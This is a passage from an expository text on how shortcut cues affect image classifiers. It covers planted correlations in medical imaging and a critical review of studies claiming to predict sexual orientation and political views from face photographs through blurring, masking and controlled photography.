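A model could use race and still have equal AUCs across racial groups. If it added the same amount to every Black patient's score, the order of those patients' scores wouldn't change, so neither would their AUC, but more of them would cross the threshold and false alarms would rise. A real difference between the groups could have the same effect, for instance if one group were sicker in ways the labels don't record. Lotfinia and colleagues say their tests don't identify the cause. The tests could also have missed moderate differences in AUC, since in MIMIC-CXR a typical gap had to exceed about 0.08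 to count as significant, even before correction for the number of models.

Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view. This fits an explanation based on how hospitals take the images but doesn't establish it, because adjusting thresholds could also reduce a gap with some other cause.

### Planting a correlation

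To test directly whether a model relies on race, researchers would have to change only what reveals race in an X-ray, and nobody knows what that is. But they can control how strongly an attribute correlates with the disease in the training data, then test the trained network on data where the correlation is different.

The *phi coefficient* (φ) measures how closely two yes-or-no properties match. Here is an invented training set of 96 patients:

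| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Lacks the attribute | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 96 |

To calculate φ, multiply the two counts on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, subtract the product of the other two counts, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

φ = (36 × 36 − 12 × 12) ÷ √(48 × 48 × 48 × 48) = 1,152 ÷ 2,304 = 0.5

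If φ is 0, the attribute carries no information about the disease. If φ is 1, every diseased patient has the attribute and no healthy patient does, and at −1 the reverse is true. In a table with equal totals like this one, a model that predicted disease from the attribute alone would be right for (1 + φ) ÷ 2 of the patients, which is 75% here.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, planted the most extreme correlation, with φ equal to 1. Their main data came from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, and the model's task was to detect heart failure. They first tested how well a model could identify each attribute from the X-rays. The AUC was 0.97 for a pacemaker, 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity, 0.72 for age and 0.66 for race.

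The value for race is much lower than in the later study by Gichoya and colleagues, who suggest that the training method caused the difference. The small amount of data may be a simpler explanation. About 9% of the patients were Black, so the network probably learned from fewer than a hundred Black patients.

Jabbour and colleagues then selected training patients so that, for example, every patient with heart failure was female and every patient without it was male. For comparison they trained another network on a set of similar size with no such correlation. They tested both on patients among whom the attribute and the disease were unrelated, and repeated the experiment with pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The results for sex were:

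| Data and diagnosis | AUC, no correlation in training | AUC, perfect correlation in training |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients, heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

In MIMIC-CXR the network had become almost useless for detecting pneumonia. Performance also dropped substantially when the planted attribute was age, obesity or race, but not when it was a pacemaker, even though the pacemaker was the easiest attribute to read. Few patients had pacemakers, so that estimate was imprecise. Still, the harm from a planted correlation evidently didn't depend only on how easily the network could read the attribute.

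Selecting patients by an attribute also changes other things about the training set. To deal with this, Jabbour and colleagues added an artificial cue to the same set of X-rays. They blurred one group's images slightly more than the other's, and varied how hard the difference was to detect. When a network could tell the two levels of blur apart with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.85, making the blur match the diagnosis in training clearly reduced performance on test images where it didn't match. The effect was much weaker when the difference was harder to detect (AUC 0.73).

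They also found a partial remedy. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia in data without the planted correlation, then trained only its last layer to detect heart failure in the skewed data. When the planted correlation was between heart failure and age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84. The attributes a network can exploit therefore depend partly on what its earlier layers have learned to represent.

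### Weaker correlations

Perfect correlations are rare in hospitals. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested weaker correlations in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, using the imaging device instead of a patient attribute as the planted cue. *Photoacoustic imaging* sends pulses of light into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs them. The researchers had calf images of 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries and 142 healthy volunteers, taken with two machines of the same model.

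The machines left traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors. The researchers corrected the visible traces, but a network could still tell the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. They then built training sets of 96 people, with the same totals as in the table above, for nine values of φ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. For each value, they trained a group of networks to diagnose the disease and averaged the networks' predictions.

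For the tests they used 64 other people, 16 for each combination of machine and health. They measured how often the networks were right in each of the four groups and calculated what the overall performance would be at any value of φ. Sensitivity, the share of diseased people whom the networks correctly identify, is:

Sensitivity at φ = (1 + φ) ÷ 2 × sensitivity on machine 1 + (1 − φ) ÷ 2 × sensitivity on machine 2

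Suppose the networks label everyone from machine 1 diseased and everyone from machine 2 healthy. Their sensitivity is 100% on machine 1 and 0% on machine 2, so their overall sensitivity is 100% when φ is 1, 50% when φ is 0, and 0% when φ is −1. These networks would look perfect on a test set with the same correlation as the training set.

The real networks behaved like this when Bender and colleagues trained them on a perfect correlation. Those trained with φ at −0.5 did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and did steadily worse as it weakened and reversed. Those trained with φ at 0 performed about equally well whatever the correlation in the test data. Bias was already evident at 0.25, where answering from the machine alone would be right only 62.5% of the time.

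The networks trained without a correlation also show that information can be readable but barely used. Their early and middle layers still contained a good deal of information about the machine, yet it had little apparent effect on their diagnoses. The earlier layers of the biased networks contained it too, but in their case the training data had made it useful.

### From planted correlations to real networks

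These experiments show that networks *can* come to rely on an attribute when doing so improves their performance on the training data. The researchers trained new networks on data they had arranged for this purpose, so the results don't show that any published network relies on race. A hospital's own data might contain a much weaker correlation, or none.

The disease labels that Gichoya and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how strongly race and diagnosis are correlated. Together, the labels predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61. If a single yes-or-no label had done that, in data with equal totals, the correlation (φ) would be 0.22. The correlation for any one disease is probably weaker, so race itself would usually be a poor guide to the diagnosis.

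That is some reason to doubt that race is a major shortcut in these data, but Bender and colleagues found bias at an only slightly stronger correlation. They suggest that it also matters how easy the shortcut is relative to the task. In their images, the machine was trivial to identify, while the disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77. Chest X-rays show a similar gap between race and disease, with networks trained to recognise race scoring well above 0.9 and Sutariya and Petersen's diagnostic network scoring 0.76.

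Lotfinia and colleagues mention shortcut testing, a method by Brown and colleagues that is meant to narrow this gap in the evidence. It trains a network on more than one task at once to assess whether shortcut learning contributes to differences between groups. But this also involves training new networks, so a fixed-model test of a particular diagnostic network still isn't possible until someone isolates what reveals race in an X-ray.

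## Blurring and masking in the dispute over sexual orientation and faces

Nobody knows what reveals race in an X-ray, but photographs of faces contain many plausible cues to sexual orientation, because people decide how to groom themselves, where to hold the camera and which picture to post. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a model could distinguish gay people from straight people using their dating photographs, and that part of the difference lay in the shape of their faces. Critics answered that the model was probably responding to makeup, glasses and camera angles. Two researchers later repeated the experiment and blurred or masked the photographs to find out where the information was.

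### From dating photographs to hormones

Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. Everyone pictured was white and had identified themselves as gay or straight. The researchers cropped each picture to the face and used VGG-Face, a network others had trained to recognise celebrities, to convert it into 4,096 numbers. They reduced these to 500 and fitted a *logistic regression*, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability.

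They built another model from the positions of points that commercial software had located on the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and outline of the face. This model received no information about skin, hair or makeup. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, gives the main results:

| Wang and Kosinski's tests | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, one photograph per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
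| VGG-Face, five photographs per person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Positions of facial points, five photographs | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Outline of the face alone | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |

In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the model ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 would be gay, compared with 7 in a random 100. The model's AUC of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the men it picks out are gay.

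Wang and Kosinski concluded from the comparison with human judges that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than people can perceive. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a critique from the teachers of a university course on misleading uses of data, objects that the comparison was unfair because the model was trained on thousands of labelled photographs, while the judges had no such training. People may see the same baseball cap or sideburns but not know how much weight to give them.

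The result for the outline of the face mattered most for the biological argument, because grooming can't easily change the shape of a jaw. According to the *prenatal hormone theory*, gay men were exposed to too little of the male hormones before birth and lesbians to too much. These hormones also shape the face, so the theory predicts somewhat feminine faces in gay men and somewhat masculine ones in lesbians. Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that their model ranked as most and least likely to be gay. For men, the average of the "most likely" faces had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average of the "least likely" faces, and the women's averages differed in roughly the opposite way. The researchers concluded that their results gave "strong support" to the theory.

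Besides an accurate model, that conclusion requires that the points on the photograph reflect the shape of the head rather than the position of the camera, and that hormones before birth caused the heads to differ. Calling Bullshit lists other possible causes of a real difference, including genes, diet and exercise. It also argues that the experiment was a weak test of the theory, because if the faces had not differed, supporters could have said that the hormones mainly affect behaviour. The average faces also exaggerate any difference that exists, because they came only from the people the model classified with the most confidence.

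In their reply, Kosinski and Wang write more cautiously that agreement with the theory doesn't prove it but does support the validity of their findings. They call this agreement perhaps the most important reason to think that the model responds to faces and not to something unrelated. But it can't support that conclusion, because style would produce the same pattern. Kosinski and Wang report that the lesbians in their sample wore less eye makeup than the straight women and wore baseball caps more often. A model that responded only to makeup and caps would also rank "gender-atypical" people as more likely to be gay.

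### Makeup, glasses and the angle of the camera

Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, both Google researchers, and the Princeton psychologist Todorov proposed the best-known alternative in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They started from the published average faces. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, unlike the average lesbian. The average gay man seemed to wear glasses, as did the average lesbian, though more faintly. The average straight man had more facial hair and darker skin than the gay one.

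To see whether such differences were real, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation. Straight women did wear more eyeshadow. Gay men and women were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than other men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 29% more likely to work outdoors.

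Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men's fainter beards and lighter skin might reflect lower exposure or response to male hormones. In the survey, the difference in facial hair disappeared among men in their forties, which suggests that it reflects fashion more than biology. Working outdoors is also a simpler explanation for a tan than hormones.

Makeup and beards can't explain the results from facial points, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed camera angle as the explanation. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead. If straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women high, the points will shift in the way Wang and Kosinski found, even if the heads are the same shape.

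Kosinski and Wang reply that VGG-Face was trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, so its output should depend little on anything that changes between pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, that count against this. White used the network's output to distinguish happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time, and to pick out the faces turned to the right in a set of 576 images without error. So information about expression and pose was at least available in the numbers that Wang and Kosinski used.

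Wang and Kosinski had also tested their model on photographs of gay men from Facebook, with similar results. They took this as evidence that dating photographs are not especially revealing. The critics point out that people choose their Facebook pictures too. In an earlier study, participants guessed men's orientation correctly about 58% of the time from pictures the men had posted themselves, and 52% from pictures the men's friends had posted.

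### Seven questions and 70%

The survey also produced a striking comparison. Suppose someone must say which of two women is the lesbian, knowing only whether each wears eyeshadow. If just one of them does, the guesser names the other. If both or neither do, the guesser tosses a coin. This rule is right for 63% of pairs. Its accuracy depends only on the gap between the groups:

Accuracy = ½ + (share of straight women who wear eyeshadow − share of lesbians who do) ÷ 2

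An accuracy of 63% therefore implies a gap of about 26 percentage points. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added six questions, about makeup in general, coloured lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors. A simple model using all seven answers was right for 70% of pairs, almost matching the 71% that Wang and Kosinski obtained for women from one photograph. Guessing from height, which is mostly biological, was right for 51% of pairs.

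This shows that an accuracy of 71% is no evidence of a hidden signal in the facial bones, since ordinary habits predict sexual orientation about as well. But it can't show that the photograph model used those habits, because two equally accurate models can rely on entirely different cues, like the invented models in the first section that used only A or only B. The survey answers also came from different people than the photographs did, and nobody checked how much of what they described would be visible in a cropped photograph. For men, the essay gives no figure to compare with the 81%.

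A better test would give both models the same pairs of women. If one model is right for 70% of pairs and the other for 71%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will choose the same woman in about 58% of pairs (0.70 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.29). If the photograph model relies mainly on the seven habits, they should agree far more often. Even frequent agreement would leave some doubt, because the habits could be correlated with face shape, but agreement near 58% would be strong evidence that the photograph model uses something else.

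### Twenty-five coloured squares

Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated both of Wang and Kosinski's experiments on 20,910 photographs from three dating sites. The users were between 18 and 35 and came from many countries. He then added a model of his own, for which he shrank each cropped face to 5 by 5 pixels and trained a logistic regression on the 75 colour values, three per pixel.

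| Leuner's models | Men, one photograph | Women, one photograph | Men, three photographs | Women, three photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Positions of facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 5 by 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

In his summary, Leuner describes the one-photograph figures, such as 68% and 77%, as accuracies, but they are AUCs. When he shrank each photograph to a single pixel, the AUC from one photograph was barely better than chance.

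The 25 squares of the blurred picture still carry some information about the shape and size of facial features, although Leuner writes that they carry none. The crop always places the face in the same position, so each square covers roughly the same part of every head. A beard darkens the bottom row, a cap darkens the top row, and a wide jaw fills more of the lower corners than a narrow one. So although the squares did as well as a detailed map of the features, that result doesn't show that the face hardly matters. Gichoya and colleagues' networks could still predict race to some extent from X-rays of 4 by 4 pixels, which also preserve a rough layout. The near failure of the single pixel suggests that most of the signal lay in the arrangement of the colours rather than their average.

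Leuner also trained a new model on the blurred pictures, so the result shows that coarse colour in his photographs is a cue a model could use. It does not show that his VGG-Face model relied on that cue, let alone that Wang and Kosinski's model did.

Leuner suggests several possible causes of the colour difference, including makeup, studio lighting, photo editing and the way different websites compress images. The last deserves more attention than he gives it. All the straight people in his data came from one general dating site, while 90% of the gay men's photographs he downloaded and 93% of the gay women's came from two other sites that cater only to gay users. A model could therefore do well by recognising the site, much as a network could have separated the retinal photographs by the department that took them. This could happen even if the sites processed images in the same way. If they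 attracted users from different countries, skin colour and typical phone cameras might differ, and 25 squares could capture some of that.

Leuner could have checked this by testing his models only on people from the general site. He had downloaded 11,030 photographs of gay men and 5,951 of gay women from it. Many would have failed his quality checks, but a test needs fewer photographs than training does.

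The way he divided the data may also have raised the scores. He appears to have split it by photograph rather than by person, so the model could have been trained on one picture of someone and tested on another. This is a particular risk with VGG-Face, which was trained to recognise the same person in different pictures.

### Does a new look change the answer?

Leuner also ran a fixed-model test, which bears more directly on what his models relied on. The eyeshadow essay included portraits of its authors in two styles, and Leuner got their permission to use three pairs. The pictures in each pair differed in glasses and by more than 11 degrees in camera angle. The men also changed their facial hair and the woman her makeup. Each of Leuner's three models gave the same label to both pictures in every pair.

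A model that guessed at random would match on all three pairs one time in eight. Leuner multiplies this across the three models and gets 1 in 512. But that calculation assumes the models are independent, although he trained them on the same photographs, and that each model labels half of all people gay. A model that gave 80% of people the same label would match on a random pair 68% of the time, and on all three pairs 31% of the time.

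The labels are also a coarse measure. If new glasses moved a person's score from 0.9 to 0.6, the model would be relying on the glasses, but the label would stay the same. The pairs also had similar backgrounds, lighting and clothing, which Leuner acknowledges could have helped the blurred-image model. So the test gives some evidence against the idea that these models respond to little besides glasses, beards and camera angle, but a test of three people can't show that such things have no influence.

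In another experiment, he left facial hair in the photographs but removed its link with the label. In his data, 57% of straight men's photographs and 44% of gay men's showed facial hair. He selected 1,969 photographs for each combination of orientation and facial hair, so that facial hair no longer predicted orientation, and trained a new model. The AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.68 before.

A small drop is roughly what we should expect. By the formula above, a gap of 13 points lets someone who knows only about facial hair choose correctly in 56.5% of pairs, and other cues can easily make up for the loss of such a weak one. The balanced sample also equalised only the presence of facial hair, not its style. As with any retrained ablation, the original model may still have used the cue.

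Leuner did the same for glasses, again only for men, and again got 0.67. This result is nearly uninformative because 20% of the gay men and 20% of the straight men in his data wore glasses, so there was no link between glasses and sexual orientation to remove. The link was large among the women, where 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses, but he had too few straight women with glasses to run the test.

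Leuner's evidence on camera angle is more useful. Like Wang and Kosinski, he had discarded photographs in which the head tipped up or down by more than 10 degrees. In the remaining photographs, the correlation between this angle and orientation was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. If the angles follow a bell curve in both groups, those correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.56 and 0.52. The models based on facial points reached 0.72 and 0.62, so this angle alone is unlikely to explain their performance. Smiling might explain more, since it moves many of the points, and the straight women and gay men smiled more in Leuner's average faces.

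The replication also weakened the evidence from the outline of the face. Wang and Kosinski had found the outline at least as informative as any other part. In Leuner's data, the eyes were the most informative part, while the outline was the least informative for women and among the least informative for men. His sample was younger and more varied, which might explain some of the difference. Still, if hormones shaped the jaw as the theory requires, one would expect the jaw to be especially informative in a second large sample of photographs too.

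### Masking everything except the border

Dawei Wang (not the Wang who worked with Kosinski) ran a more careful version in *Where Do We Come From?* (2022). He took all his photographs from one American dating site and used software to select white people aged 18 to 40. He matched gay and straight users on age and number of photographs, which left 10,340 women and 5,124 men. In each split, he put all of a person's photographs in either the training set or the test set.

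He followed Wang and Kosinski's method with VGG-Face, then covered the middle of every photograph with a rectangle and repeated the procedure with larger and larger rectangles. In a separate series he blurred the photographs by shrinking them and enlarging them again. At every step he fitted a new logistic regression, while VGG-Face itself stayed the same. These AUCs average the model's predictions over all of a person's photographs:

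| What remained of the photograph | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.662 | 0.702 |
| Outer half of the area | 0.602 | 0.620 |
| Border with 3.3% of the area | 0.568 | 0.540 |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 0.594 | 0.623 |
| 5 by 5 pixels | 0.578 | 0.575 |
| One pixel | 0.563 | 0.529 |

In a picture 224 pixels wide, a border with 3.3% of the area is less than two pixels thick, so it is surprising that a model could learn anything from it. An AUC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing, though Dawei Wang calls the effect large.

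For men, the border did hardly any better than one pixel of average colour. It may therefore have conveyed little more than how bright the picture was. Dawei Wang tested brightness separately, using a mask shaped to divide each photograph into face and background. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average brightness was:

| Region | Straight men | Gay men | Straight women | Lesbians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
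| Face | 0.426 | 0.443 | 0.447 | 0.440 |
| Background | 0.397 | 0.415 | 0.359 | 0.348 |

Gay men's photographs were brighter than straight men's by almost the same amount in the face and in the background. Lighter skin, which the hormonal explanation implies, should not brighten the background. Lighting, location or photo editing explains the pattern more easily. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a seemingly biological difference in the average faces came at least partly from how people took or chose their pictures.

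Dawei Wang also had software rate each photograph for 12 features: six facial expressions, three head angles, smiling, open eyes and glasses. A model given only these ratings reached an AUC of 0.609 for women and 0.551 for men. Smiling was the most informative feature. The ratings left out makeup, hair and clothing, so they probably understate how much a person's presentation reveals.

The journal version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), goes too far in its abstract by stating that the algorithm used these differences in presentation to classify people. Dawei Wang fitted a new model to each masked or blurred set, so the experiments show only that brightness and borders are cues a model could use. Wang could easily have tested whether the whole-photograph model relied on them by keeping that model fixed, brightening the straight men's pictures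 or replacing their backgrounds, and counting how many scores changed.

Masking also divides a photograph by location, whereas the dispute is about causes. The middle of the picture shows the face's bone structure along with any eyeshadow, beard, glasses or smile, so the fall from 0.702 to 0.620 when the middle is masked could reflect the loss of any of these. In a tight crop, the border can include hair, neck or clothing as well as background.

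With one photograph per person, Dawei Wang's 5-by-5 blurred images gave an AUC of 0.565 for women and 0.564 for men, compared with 0.72 and 0.63 for Leuner's blurred images. Leuner used different sites for gay and straight users and included a wider range of countries, which could explain some of the gap. Dawei Wang also enlarged the blurred images and passed them through VGG-Face, which had not been trained to describe coloured squares and may have lost some of the information, while Leuner gave the colour values directly to his model. Measuring how much each difference contributed would require running both methods on the same photographs.

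### What the two studies replicated

Kosinski and Wang list Leuner's and Dawei Wang's studies as successful replications of their work. But Dawei Wang presents his study as an "alternate narrative" to their hormonal explanation, and his results support much of what Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had argued. The two uses of his data are compatible, because a study can replicate a result while disputing the explanation for it.

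Wang and Kosinski's narrowest claim was that software made for recognising faces can help predict orientation from the pictures people post. Both later studies support this, and Dawei Wang's is the stronger evidence because all his photographs came from one site. Neither supports the claim that hormones before birth produced the difference. Leuner's results from facial points are weak evidence that face shape contributes, given the problem with his sites and the possible effect of smiling. Dawei Wang thinks shape and presentation probably both contribute, but says dating photographs are unsuitable for separating them. He recommends pictures taken under controlled conditions, which later work on other traits used.

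The critics can cite both studies as evidence that cues other than face shape are available, but not as proof that such cues explain all of the original model's accuracy.

Kosinski and Wang add that the threat to privacy remains even if every difference comes from grooming or fashion, since people make many of these choices without thinking. Dawei Wang agrees and warns that masking or blurring one's face doesn't fully hide one's orientation. The warning is correct, but the remaining risk from a single feature is small. Dawei Wang obtained an AUC of 0.568 from the border. In the earlier example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, a model with that AUC would place about 10 gay men among the 100 highest-ranked, assuming its scores follow bell curves of equal width. A random 100 would include 7, and the top 100 in Kosinski and Wang's example included 47.

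### The reshuffled data

A more basic question is whether the original numbers are right. Wang and Kosinski had put an anonymised version of their data and code online. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman posted a reanalysis that an anonymous psychologist had sent him.

Wang and Kosinski wrote that they had removed some users at random to make the gay and straight groups similar in size and age. The reanalysts shuffled the full list 5 million times and applied the published trimming procedure each time. Every run left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, whereas the paper reports 3,947 and 3,441. The reanalysts concluded that someone must have arranged the list by hand. Gelman doubts that this is the only possible explanation, but agrees that the data set does not seem to have been assembled quite as the paper describes.

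The reanalysts then took a version of the data from February 2023, reshuffled it once, trimmed it and refitted the model. Every AUC was below 0.57, well below the published 0.81 and 0.71. Gelman writes that the reanalysts seem to have been very careful, but that he had not looked at the raw data or tried to run the code.

If the result is correct, it is much more damaging than the discrepancy in the counts. According to comments in the shared code, the researchers added a little random noise to protect people's identities, so results might be "minimally different" from the paper's, but a fall in AUC from 0.81 to below 0.57 isn't minimal. A mistake in the reanalysis could also produce this fall. Changing the order of the people should make little difference as long as each face keeps its label. If the shuffle moved the labels but not the faces, the AUC would drop to about 0.5 however much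 information the faces contained. Gelman's post doesn't establish which of these happened, and it includes no reply from Wang and Kosinski. Their note, last updated in March 2022, predates the data behind the low AUCs.

Judging by the independent studies, classifiers can probably achieve an AUC above 0.57 on photographs of this kind. With one photograph per person, Dawei Wang obtained 0.687 for women, close to the original study's 0.71. For men, Wang obtained 0.644 and Leuner obtained 0.68, both below the 0.81 that made the original study famous.

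## Photographs taken under fixed conditions: politics and criminality

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with dating-site photographs by removing a suspected cue before taking the picture. If everyone wears the same black T-shirt, clothing can't predict anything, and nobody has to find and erase it later.

Holding a cue constant when the photographs are taken has two advantages over editing it out afterwards. The network is given ordinary photographs, without black rectangles or blurred patches. The cue also leaves no trace, unlike a masked lung or a blurred beard.

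The main drawback of taking photographs under fixed conditions is that each person has to be brought in, so samples are small and often consist of students. Researchers can also control only the conditions they think of and are able to hold constant. As with any ablation that involves retraining, a new model fitted to these photographs doesn't show what an earlier model relied on.

### Politics in pictures people chose

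*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had stated their politics on Facebook or a dating site. The method was much the same as in the studies of sexual orientation, but with a newer face-recognition network, VGGFace2. A logistic regression predicted whether each person was liberal or conservative. The model correctly classified 72% of pairs made up of one liberal and one conservative from the American dating site. Part of this accuracy came from demographics, since older people, men and white people in the United States are more often conservative. When both people had the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy was 68%.

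Kosinski also tested cues that people can name. On the Facebook pictures, the full model was right for 73% of pairs, compared with 58% for head direction alone, 57% for facial expression, and 51–52% for glasses or facial hair. Together, these cues gave 59%. Kosinski infers that the full model used many other features. But software estimated the poses and expressions with some error, so 59% probably understates how much they reveal. Kosinski acknowledges that better measurements of such temporary features might explain all of the model's accuracy. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), he stressed that pictures of faces contain many factors that aren't biological.

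Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, looked for some of those factors in 3,288 portraits of candidates in Danish local elections. They trained one network for men and one for women to predict whether a candidate's party was on the left or the right. Heat maps suggested that the women's network used mostly the face, but the men's also used shirt collars. When the researchers cropped the men's pictures more tightly and retrained the network, its accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, the same as that of the women's network.

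This retrained ablation suggests that the area around the face carried some information, but the four-point difference could be chance, because the test sets for men and women together held only about 490 portraits. Cropping also doesn't remove facial expressions, and the networks gave happier faces a somewhat higher probability of being right-wing, with correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women.

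### Politics in the laboratory

In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) controlled these cues when taking the photographs. Their 591 participants, recruited at a private American university, had an average age of 22 and were mostly liberal. Each participant put on a black T-shirt, took off any jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped away any makeup until a fresh wipe came back clean. Ties, pins and a headband held back their hair. They sat upright in front of a plain background, with the camera at eye level, and relaxed their faces while breathing out.

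The researchers measured political views on a five-question scale and removed the part of the scores that age, gender and ethnicity could explain. They then used linear regression to predict what remained from VGGFace2's output, predicting each person's score with a model fitted to everyone else. The correlation between the predictions and the remaining scores was 0.22.

That looks much worse than 72%, but the two numbers are on different scales. Guessing gives a correlation of 0 and a pair accuracy of 50%. The correlation also includes moderates, while the pairs always contain one liberal and one conservative. A rough conversion is possible if we suppose that there are two groups of equal size, and that the model's scores in each follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. Then:

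Correlation = d ÷ √(d² + 4)

Share of pairs correct = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A correlation of 0.22 gives a d of 0.45, and Φ(0.32) is about 63%. In the other direction, 72% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.38, the figure Kosinski and colleagues give.

The Danish result is the share of individual people whom the network labelled correctly, so it needs converting too. Under the same assumptions, and with the best possible cutoff, that share is Φ(d ÷ 2).

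| Study | Photographs | Published result | Rough share of pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, American dating site | Chosen by users | 72% of pairs | 72% |
| Kosinski, same age, gender and ethnicity | Chosen by users | 68% of pairs | 68% |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Campaign portraits | 61% of people | 65% |
| Kosinski and colleagues | Laboratory | Correlation of 0.22 | 63% |

Most of the drop from 68% to 63% may come from differences in who was compared, rather than from grooming, expression and pose. The dating-site study left out centrists and people who didn't know their politics, keeping about a quarter of users at each end. If political views in the laboratory sample followed a bell curve, comparing only its most liberal and most conservative quarters would give about 66%, or anywhere from 61% to 71% given the uncertainty in the correlation (0.15 to 0.30). These estimates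 are crude, especially for a sample that leaned so far to one side.

The laboratory model also had far fewer examples to learn from. Kosinski and colleagues say that the smaller sample and the control of self-presentation could each have lowered its accuracy. Fitting the same model to 591 ordinary profile pictures of similar students would help separate the two effects.

The researchers report that human raters did about as well as the model, with a correlation of 0.21. This result adds little support because it is the highest of 15, each obtained by averaging a different number of ratings per face. It came from 145 faces with 11 ratings each. The correlation was 0.02 with one rating per face, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 again with thirteen, and the number of faces fell as the number of ratings rose.

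A test on politicians is more convincing. The researchers took a model fitted only to the white participants' laboratory photographs and applied it to official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian legislators. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13, which corresponds to ranking about 57% of pairs correctly. The model can't have learned about beards or makeup from people who had none, so it must have learned something else that carries over to ordinary portraits. The correlation might still reflect which faces voters prefer in each party's candidates, a problem the researchers raise about earlier studies of politicians.

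### The tilt of the head

The clearest difference Kosinski and colleagues could identify was that liberals had smaller lower faces. In the average pictures, liberals' noses and lips also sat slightly lower. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, argue that a face looks this way when the head tips forward. The participants had been told to keep their chins at a right angle to their bodies, but nothing held their heads in place.

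Kosinski and colleagues accept that head position may have played some part. They think a large effect is unlikely, because even in uncontrolled pictures its correlation with politics was only 0.10. But 0.10 isn't small next to 0.22, and head direction classified 58% of pairs correctly on Facebook, which corresponds to about 0.14 by the conversion above. On the other hand, the laboratory procedure must have made tilt vary less than it does in profile pictures. The researchers also averaged each face with its mirror image, which helps with heads turned to the side but not with heads tipped forward or back.

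In an ablation in the same paper, the researchers divided the pictures into 1,024 small squares, masked one square at a time in every picture and refitted the model. Masking the eyes, eyebrows, bridge of the nose, corners of the mouth or the groove above the upper lip changed the predictions most, while masking hair or background made almost no difference. This is good evidence that hair and background no longer mattered. It doesn't rule out that the model relied on tilt, however, because tilt shifts every feature of the face at once and a model could still detect it with any one square covered.

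Andrews and colleagues suggest a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still. Another option is to photograph the same people with their chins slightly raised and slightly lowered, and run the existing model on both pictures. If a few degrees of tilt changed a person's score by as much as the usual gap between liberals and conservatives, tilt would be a serious rival explanation.

Even if a difference in face shape were confirmed, its cause would still be unknown. The paper's public summary refers to "inherent facial characteristics", but its introduction lists several ways face and politics could become linked. Genes or hormones might affect both. People might treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person's views changed to match, or habits such as diet and drinking might alter the face.

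Recent research on personality also has the problem of self-chosen pictures. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, derived personality scores from photographs of 96,000 business-school graduates, using LinkedIn data, and found that the scores predicted pay and promotion. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* gives both biology and the way people present themselves in photographs as possible reasons. The link with pay doesn't show which is responsible, since people with better-paid jobs may also buy better portraits. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) uses heat maps to find which parts of the face matter for predicting personality type, but when the mouth is highlighted, the model could be using either its shape or a smile. The paper disclaims any fixed link between these patterns and real personality.

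### Criminals from one source, everyone else from another

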